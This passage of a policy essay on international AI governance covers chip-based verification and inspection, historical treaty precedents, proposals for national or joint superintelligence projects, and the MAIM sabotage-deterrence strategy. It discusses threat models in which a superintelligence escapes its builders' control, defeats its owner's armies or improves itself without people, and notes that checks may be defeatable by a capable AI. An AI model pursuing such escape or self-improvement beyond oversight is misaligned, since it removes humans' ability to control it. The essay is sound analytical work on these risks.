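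### Watching what the chips do

A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that record how much work they do, and a protected mode that can confirm what software they are running. Ansari considers the counters weak evidence against a determined cheat because they were designed to find faults. As of April 2026, the protected mode also could not confirm the software for a job spread over many chips, which is how developers train every leading model.

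Researchers have proposed chips that count their own operations securely, produce a cryptographic record of a training run, or stop working without a valid licence. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Secure counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. If work had started in spring 2026, it would be widespread enough some time between late 2031 and 2034. Remote off-switches also face a political problem, because they would let the few countries that produce advanced chips disable everyone else's. Giving several governments a joint veto might help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

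These chips do not need to be perfectly secure. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering should leave evidence they can find. This makes sense for a treaty between states, because a state with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive and hard to hide.

Equipment that sits outside the chip may arrive sooner, since inspectors could add it to existing machines. One kind records the data passing between chips, so that a trusted computer can later rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches such a device but does not try to solve the problem of undeclared chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects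 already under way. Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Such testing is a good way to find out whether the methods work, but a rack is very small compared with a data centre.

Sensors can also measure electricity. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the current that an H200 GPU drew during training, ordinary use and other computing, including some training during periods declared as ordinary use. Site-wide power meters and infrared satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but high power use alone doesn't show that it is training AI, because climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no published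 study that measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

False alarms could overwhelm inspectors. Software that combines power, network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the owner cooperated. If an equally accurate tool checked 1,000 jobs for forbidden training, and 10 were forbidden, it would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 permitted ones, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Inspectors could handle that many if they had the right to ask questions and look at the code, but with satellites alone they couldn't reliably tell which alarms were real.

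Satellites would not detect small training runs. BLOOM, an earlier language model, took about $5.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train, a little over half the draft treaty's upper limit. Its training used about 150 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as a supermarket.

### Asking the people

Whistleblower schemes, interviews and spying need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they are unsure how much, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure within the year is 63% when 100 people know and less than 10% when ten do. Large AI projects have needed many staff, which makes violations easier to detect, but AI is taking over much of the research and could leave fewer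 people who would know about one. If the government itself is cheating, a whistleblower may also risk prison or worse.

The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in 2026 would see more than any satellite could. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes extending this arrangement to governments. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading laboratories, with read-only access to messages, experiment logs and code. They could also question employees and use AI to search the records. The article argues that existing tools are enough for this, so governments have no technical reason to wait.

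This is probably right for declared laboratories. Leading companies already record most of what their researchers and machines do, and a major project in the same building would be very hard to run without leaving traces. Chip sales records would still have to show that no large project existed elsewhere.

It is harder to know whether either government would agree, because inspectors who can read a laboratory's code can also learn how to build its models. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states can steal most of these secrets anyway. Even so, the leading country would give up the secrets it had managed to protect, and its rival could use them to catch up if the agreement failed. Baker and colleagues therefore devote much of their work to checks that confirm compliance without revealing models or data. Those checks are years away, so governments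 that want an agreement soon would have to accept a loss of secrecy.

### What would weaken control through chips

Better algorithms weaken every method that depends on finding large groups of chips, just as they weaken a treaty's FLOP limits. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and don't promise that it would catch smaller ones.

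Training may also spread across many locations. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using machines on different continents and ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether such projects can keep up with the leaders. Ansari thinks that if they can, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

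A developer can often improve a model's performance without a larger training run by having it do more computing before it answers. This is part of inference, the computing that happens when people or programs use a finished model. Ordinary customers also pay for inference, so an inspector who sees busy chips has no reason to suspect anything. The use of inference is growing, but according to Ansari, researchers have not yet worked out a full system for governing it.

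The concentration of chip making could end as well. Ansari cites assessments that put an independent Chinese chip supply years or decades away, and others that find Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. Export controls make other countries dependent on American approval for now, but very strict ones may push China to develop its own chip industry faster. An agreement that relied on a few Western and Taiwanese companies would then have to bring in Chinese manufacturers as equal partners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

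These changes could arrive before the best monitoring chips do. An agreement in the next few years would have to rely on sales records, site visits and inspectors inside laboratories, adding the prototypes as they are shown to work.

### Nuclear, biological and ozone agreements

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging precedent for inspection, because it suggests that enemies can tolerate intrusive inspections when both fear the alternative. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place atomic energy under international control, failed. But from the late 1980s American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and counted weapons, and the inspections continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

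However, counting missiles taught inspectors little about how to build better ones, and both countries could still deter an attack. An AI inspector may learn exactly what a rival needs to build better systems, and a country that cheats may hope for a decisive advantage. Nuclear inspectors have also missed hidden work. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency was visiting Iraq's declared sites while the government pursued a secret weapons programme. The programme's extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War.

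The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States had renounced biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use. In the moratorium model's terms, the Americans preferred to hold back whatever their rival did, and the Soviet leaders preferred to race. AI is more like biology than nuclear weapons in that the same equipment serves peaceful and dangerous work. Unlike biology, AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, at least for now, and inspectors could count them.

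The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the treaty's limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Cheating can also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after that. A secret training run releases nothing that a distant instrument could recognise in the same way. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas nobody can yet offer governments a superintelligence known to be safe.

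## One project in control of advanced AI

A halt and a slowdown both depend on every capable developer holding back. Another kind of plan lets one organisation build the most advanced AI and relies on it to prevent others from building anything comparable. If this works, only one programme has to be made safe.

Such a project might become a singleton, an authority that nobody can overthrow. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator with an obedient AI, or an AI acting for itself, and it would not need to manage daily life.

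A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a speculative example in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm every other military without bloodshed. This advantage would allow the project to become a singleton, but it would still have to decide to do so.

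One country or alliance could try to win control of advanced AI, which requires a lead that its rivals cannot close. Alternatively, if rivals consent, many states could build advanced AI together and forbid it everywhere else. Both routes might end with the same monopoly.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes its central claim about superintelligence, that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". On that view, the United States cannot let an authoritarian rival build it first. Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to make AI safer. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), under his plan America could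 "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on alignment, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei argued for an "entente" strategy, in which an alliance of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that accepted its terms. Two years later, he wanted to slow AI down while keeping the United States in the lead.

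In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China also endorsed the idea, making a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about half a percent of American output in their peak years, or roughly $150 billion a year at today's output. The government might take over the AI companies, back one of them or start a project of its own.

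The history of nuclear weapons gives the plan some support. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project's scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight. Later weapons programmes were less careful, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops. A first project that gathered the best researchers and was years ahead would have the ability and time to be careful. But this is only one example, and the Manhattan Project was itself hurried by war, so it doesn't show that leading projects generally use their lead to improve safety.

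For the plan to work, the project has to do five things:

1. Keep its lead over every rival.
2. Keep its secrets, so that neither rivals nor terrorists obtain the technology by theft.
3. Align an AI far more capable than the people building it.
4. Turn the lead into control of AI development worldwide without starting a catastrophic war.
5. Give the power back, or at least put it under institutions that can restrain whoever holds it.

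If each of the plan's five parts had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, the whole plan would succeed about one time in three. Barnett and Scher add that the project could also stall, because it might need more computing power than the United States has, or because AI might prove less useful for AI research than its builders hoped.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against the plan using the two assumptions meant to justify the race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. They accept both for the sake of argument and argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

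Nuclear peace depends on each power being able to retaliate after an attack. An AI that could neutralise a rival's missiles would remove that protection, so the rival would have a strong motive to stop the project before it finished, by sabotage or war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this danger, none of which helps the case for racing. If its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, there would be nobody to race against. The United States might try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and missing researchers would probably give it away. If its rivals held off because they expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

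Similarly, keeping foreign spies from stealing the project's work protects its lead but gives a rival that is falling behind more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would go to war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and attacking a nuclear power over a few data centres would be extraordinarily risky. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, or if the race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, rivals have less reason to strike first, but the project is also less likely to gain the decisive advantage it was built to achieve.

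Losing control of the AI is the other main danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be worst in the case the plan assumes, because an AI able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. A race would also pull money and researchers away from working out how to control the AI.

Supporters reply that somebody will lead anyway. Katzke and Futerman take this argument seriously and illustrate it with an example. Suppose the American government estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence, even though it knows that doing so could cause human extinction.

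Their answer is to reduce the 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence. If both governments could verify that the other was holding back, and that chance fell below 10%, the United States would do better by holding back too. The 10% figure for the risk of building also leaves out other dangers. A 5% chance of provoking a major war and a 7% chance of a dictatorship at home (both figures invented) would bring the total risk to about 20%, and building would lose its advantage over holding back.

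How likely China is to build superintelligence may also depend on what America does. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they cite research that traces the story of a race almost entirely to people and organisations connected with the United States. They warn that an American crash programme could create the competitor it was meant to beat. China's public behaviour is limited evidence, since it could have a secret programme, but it weakens the claim that a race is already under way and that America's only choice is whether to win it.

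A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that is determined enough to race but willing to stop when it is close to winning.

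### How fast AI would have to improve

Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI moves beyond human level, determines how much a lead is worth. Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every $d$ months and one project is $L$ months ahead. The leader's AI is then

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as capable as its rival's. (Real capability has no such simple unit.) With a six-month lead, the ratio is 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 4 if it doubles every three months, and 64 if it doubles every month. The first of these gaps is an ordinary commercial lead. The last might be decisive.

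Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from 1945 to 1949. It gained great influence but came nowhere near controlling the world, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The comparison is imperfect because America had few bombs at first, but it suggests that a lead worth a few years of ordinary progress may not be decisive.

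Forethought argues that the leader's power also depends on how long rapid progress continues and how much of it can happen without third parties. If a project still needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, people it doesn't control can stop it, however good its software is.

Fast progress helps the project turn its lead into control, but leaves less time to align the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that methods for controlling one generation of AI might fail on a successor many times more capable. If progress is slow, alignment is easier, but rivals can anticipate what will happen and either catch up or interfere.

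Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, the project has a 40% chance of aligning its AI and a 90% chance of turning its lead into control. If progress is slow, the chances are 80% and 20%. The project's chance of doing both is then 36% in the fast case and 16% in the slow one, or 26% on average. Estimating the two steps separately would give 60% and 55%, and multiplying those gives 33%, which is too optimistic.

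A project might escape this conflict by building something less than a superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues report the researcher Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI could give its owner a decisive advantage without improving itself, if it were good enough at designing weapons or planning military campaigns. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the whole strategy, agree that seeking one specific capability might be much safer than building a superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. This would reduce the danger of misalignment, but a rival would be just as alarmed by an AI built to win nuclear wars.

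The 2026 evidence on whether a fast takeoff has begun is mixed. In June the Anthropic Institute stressed that AI could not yet improve itself, but by September Amodei saw self-improvement starting across the industry and speeding up progress.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported a month later that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and investment in the organisation. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement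 a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These accounts may be compatible. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a research advance and AI cuts that to zero, research goes only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. If people spend half of the saved time checking the AI's work, research goes only 1.25 times as fast. New advances may also be getting harder to find, so that a laboratory needs AI just to stay on its old trend. All four statements come from AI companies or their leaders describing their own industry. None gives a doubling time nearly short enough to make a six-month lead decisive, but they do make it harder to dismiss a fast takeoff as a distant possibility.

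The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work.

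A ratio of 7% means that the American site is about 14 times as powerful. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate behind the draft halt treaty, better algorithms would let the Chinese site match what the American one can do now in about 2.4 years. That is much longer than the six-month lead that MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI compared two buildings, while the MIRI researchers compared whole companies, which can use several sites and learn from each other's models. More chips would still matter greatly in a takeoff, since automated researchers need chips to run on. The American lead could therefore grow during a takeoff, when it would matter most and China would have most reason to fear it.

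### Building it together

A joint project is meant to turn rivals into partners. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest version, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require cloud companies to block them.

The consortium would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and would build stronger ones only after proving that these were safe. If they couldn't prove this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first benefits for members would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, made with narrow AI.

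Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether governments would accept the ban. They also concede that a large membership makes secrets harder to keep, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. Excluded countries would then have to trust the few, which weakens the claim that everyone controls the project. Dozens of models had passed the proposed limit by the middle of 2025, so it would now be harder to give MAGIC its intended monopoly on such systems.

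A "CERN for AI" would be looser. At CERN, governments share the cost of equipment that none of them could easily afford alone, and each member state has one vote on the governing council. Some supporters want a similar AI laboratory for Western allies, and others want one for the whole world. Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that CERN is a misleading precedent on security, because it has few results worth hiding, while spies on the staff of an AI project could steal a dangerous model. A shared laboratory also wouldn't stop anyone from running a competing one. Governments would have to add a ban like MAGIC's to make it the only project in the world.

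Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network from the 1960s. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because nobody can make advanced chips without them. Members would stop training the most advanced AI outside the project, and the project would hire existing companies to train it.

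The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, who could pass nothing without its votes. Countries outside the project that agreed to stop their own advanced training would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that did not agree would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

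Bostrom prefers to start from ordinary companies. Under his model, open global investment, one or more corporations develop AGI within rules set by the host government, and people and governments around the world buy shares. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host would promise not to seize the company, and other countries might hold cryptographic keys that let a large enough group of them shut down the company's data centres if the host broke its promise. Bostrom calls the model basically the status quo and does not claim great confidence in it. Its main attraction is speed, because company law and stock markets already exist, while a new international body could take years to set up.

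| Model | Who owns it | Who decides | Who has little or no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, perhaps with companies | That country's leaders | The rest of the world |
| MAGIC | Member states | Member states, perhaps with a smaller group for the riskiest research | Private developers and countries outside the treaty |
| CERN for AI | Participating governments | A council of those governments | Companies and non-members |
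| Intelsat for AGI | Mostly governments, with some private investors | Governments, with 52% of votes for the United States | Non-members and private investors |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Company boards and voting shareholders, under the host government's rules | People without savings |

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality on which 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything. Share ownership around the world has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of 0.96.

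That comparison works better for profits than for power. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and might go to the founders. If these made up 1% of all shares and the rest carried one vote each, their holders would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives the figures only as an example and would like votes to be widely spread, but founders of technology companies often insist on keeping control.

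Open investment is also a global solution only in some versions. With several competing companies, it spreads the profits but doesn't by itself make their systems safe. With one company and a ban on the rest, it works only if China and others give up their own projects in return for shares. Bostrom admits that shareholding isn't enough to make rivals stop now, and that the United States might refuse to sell them the best AI. China's government also has a recent reason to doubt that its shares would be honored, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. The invasion of Ukraine was an extreme provocation, but an AI race could also produce a serious crisis.

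### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments once considered putting a decisive technology under a single international owner. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from the uranium mines onwards, and license and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

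The Soviet Union instead wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. It also refused to give up its veto. America's allies had a majority in the United Nations, so a body that decided by vote would usually have decided against Moscow. Inspectors would have opened up a closed society and could have found military targets, and Stalin was already trying to build a bomb. The United States made trust harder by testing two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

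The main problem was that, during the transition, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States kept both the weapon and the knowledge to build it. A joint AI project would run into the same problem if the United States demanded that China stop training advanced models before handing over its own laboratories to the new body. Voting would be a problem too, because Forethought's plan encourages China to join as a junior member of an organisation with an American majority, which is close to the position Stalin refused. Rendall and colleagues also think proposals for a joint monopoly face some of the obstacles that stopped international control of atomic energy.

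Two differences give more hope for a joint AI project. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give up a weapon it already owned. And a misaligned AI, unlike a bomb, would threaten to act against whoever built it, which gives rivals a common interest that Truman and Stalin lacked. But a joint project would be harder in one respect, because private companies already earn large profits from advanced AI, whereas in 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to hand over. The Baruch Plan is a single case, but it suggests that states are more likely to agree on a joint project before one of them has a decisive lead.

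### A limited AI as guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using a more limited AI, the "AI Nanny", to stop dangerous AI. According to Turchin and colleagues, Goertzel's AI Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, be connected to surveillance systems around the world, control a large force of robots, and have explicit goals.

They distinguish four levels of intelligence that such a guardian could have:

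1. A worldwide surveillance system, with little intelligence of its own, that enforces a ban on self-improving AI.
2. An AI from a large international project that relies on stored knowledge more than on flexible reasoning. A copied human mind running at high speed could also fill this role.
3. A network of narrow AIs that act as police against dangerous systems.
4. A superintelligence as far above humans as humans are above apes.

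Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at MIRI, objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. The Nanny would have to understand what people want, resist changes to its goals and use enormous power without abusing it. Anyone who could build one could probably build an aligned superintelligence instead, and wouldn't need a Nanny.

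The objection is very strong against the superintelligent version but weak against the surveillance system. The surveillance system is closer to a way of enforcing a halt, and it raises the same fears of repression. Turchin and colleagues hope for a system in between, strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. They suggested in 2019 that building it from opaque neural networks would prevent it from improving itself. That now looks doubtful, because today's leading models are opaque neural networks and, by Amodei's account, already help build their successors.

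Even a safe Nanny would need a way to gain authority over the world. Turchin and colleagues think this might require a world government, which countries would be unlikely to accept unless an AI disaster had frightened them first. The Nanny therefore still depends on one of the two routes to a single project, winning or agreement.

### Who controls the project

Every version of the plan gives a small number of people more power than anyone has ever had. Katzke and Futerman stress that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also let its controllers overpower their own country. Aschenbrenner hoped that the American constitution would restrain the controllers. But constitutions work partly because a leader needs many other people, including soldiers who may refuse an illegal order, and a leader with an obedient AI army would need far fewer of them.

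The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned about it only after Roosevelt died. A race to superintelligence would create the same pressure for secrecy, which would give the project a good excuse to avoid oversight.

Joint ownership makes it harder to seize power, because several governments would have to collude or fail to notice that one of them was doing so. Forethought would add physical checks. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would require two-thirds of them. These checks would become less useful once the AI was running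 factories and armies, because whoever commanded those could build new data centres without the switches.

Nobody outside a successful joint project would be strong enough to resist it. A national project at least begins with powerful rivals, though its purpose is to overcome them. If the members of a worldwide consortium agreed to share power among themselves permanently, no other state could offer people a different system or a place to flee to.

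Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a single government or a project run by every country. It reasons that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone on Earth adds only about one more. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a poor one for leaving out most of humanity, since by the same reasoning it would hardly matter if a country took the vote away from nine-tenths of its citizens.

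Another safeguard is to make the AI refuse some orders. Katzke and Futerman suggest it would need to put constitutional or moral principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. This could protect people under either kind of project, but only if alignment worked and somebody trustworthy chose the principles. It would also require leaders to build a weapon that might disobey them during a race they believed they had to win.

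The final test of the project would be whether it gave up its power. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the initial rules are temporary, and members would agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. A deadline gives excluded countries something to appeal to and makes it harder for the first leaders to present their control as permanent. But if the project had gained a decisive strategic advantage by then, nobody outside it could force it to meet the deadline.

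## Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Once a project had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could restrain it, so its rivals would have to stop it earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would do so, and that expecting this could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive.

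If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, the others are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait. Each state knows the others would do this, so none tries. The arrangement needs no treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it is already the default.

Their clearest example of a bid is an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated form of recursive self-improvement, in which many AIs do AI research without people. People could still develop AI with the help of AI tools.

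### The ladder and the wider strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to wider hostilities that threaten more than AI. The lower steps give the other side a chance to back down. To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres far from cities, and avoid protecting them so heavily that only a major attack could disable them.

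Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, who may not be deterred by threats. Governments would track advanced chips and protect the files that contain powerful models, and developers would build safeguards into their products. Competitiveness means keeping up with other countries, for example by making chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan. This can conflict with deterrence, because a country that competes too successfully may look to its rivals as if it is trying to dominate AI.

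The threat of sabotage prevents a bid only if five premises hold:

1. Rivals can see the bid in time.
2. They can stop it.
3. The state making the bid believes they will try.
4. Their response does not lead to a major war.
5. All sides agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid.

### What counts as a bid

AI companies are automating their research gradually. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack. At Google DeepMind, people were still involved in about 88% of code changes in October 2026, and it is unclear whether a rival should act when that share falls to 50%, 10% or zero. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that.

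*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits through continuing talks, and a mild act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

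This is a good answer to the demand for precision. But while everyone would recognise a national blackout, a government may believe that its AI companies are far from superintelligence. It would then see the warning as unprovoked aggression.

### Seeing it in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm, model design or more efficient way of learning from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less than its American competitors, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

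A government watching its rivals might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid when the owner is only planning a cloud-computing service, and attack needlessly. It might also miss a real bid and lose everything. The second mistake looks worse, so a frightened government will lean towards attacking, and its rival, knowing this, may want to attack first. Better spying would reduce the uncertainty, but the spies could also steal the research they were sent to watch.

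The longer a recursion lasts, the more time rivals have to notice it and respond. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 20% chance each month of recognising a recursion. If it lasts six months, they have a 74% chance of noticing before it ends. If it lasts one month, they have a 20% chance, with almost no time left to act. Abecassis fears that a recursion could move too fast for a response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

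Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, expects slower and more uneven progress than either side of that dispute does. He predicts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that progress will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, no single moment would justify an attack, but no country would suddenly dominate either. MAIM is therefore most useful at intermediate speeds, where a leader could pull decisively ahead but rivals would still have time to notice.

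### Stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide or put underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He published an earlier critique with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller.

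Abecassis doubts that lesser attacks would do more than cause delay. A developer whose training run has been damaged can resume from an earlier saved copy. Even the Stuxnet worm, usually considered a great success, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the players' choices show only what people thought plausible.

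Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that a state which abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked. It might as well try. A little algebra shows when this objection succeeds. Let a successful bid be worth $W$ compared with leaving things as they are, let a failed one cost $c$, and let $q$ be the chance that rivals notice the bid and stop it. The bid is not worth making if

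$$(1-q)W < qc, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{W}{W+c}.$$

If a bidder gains 100 by succeeding and loses 1 by failing, rivals need a 99% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. They need an 80% chance if the bidder would lose 25, and a 50% chance if it would lose 100. Agencies with a 74% chance of noticing a bid and an 80% chance of stopping one they notice have a 59% chance overall, which is enough only in the last case.

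Strategists call a threat to make an action fail "deterrence by denial", and a threat to harm the actor even if the action succeeds "deterrence by punishment". Abecassis reports that denial is usually the more stable of the two. If sabotage can't reliably stop a bid, governments have to threaten the wider harm on the upper part of the ladder. Deterrence is easier than the algebra suggests, because cautious leaders may refuse a gamble that looks good on average, and leaders who fear losing control of their own AI will put a lower value on the prize.

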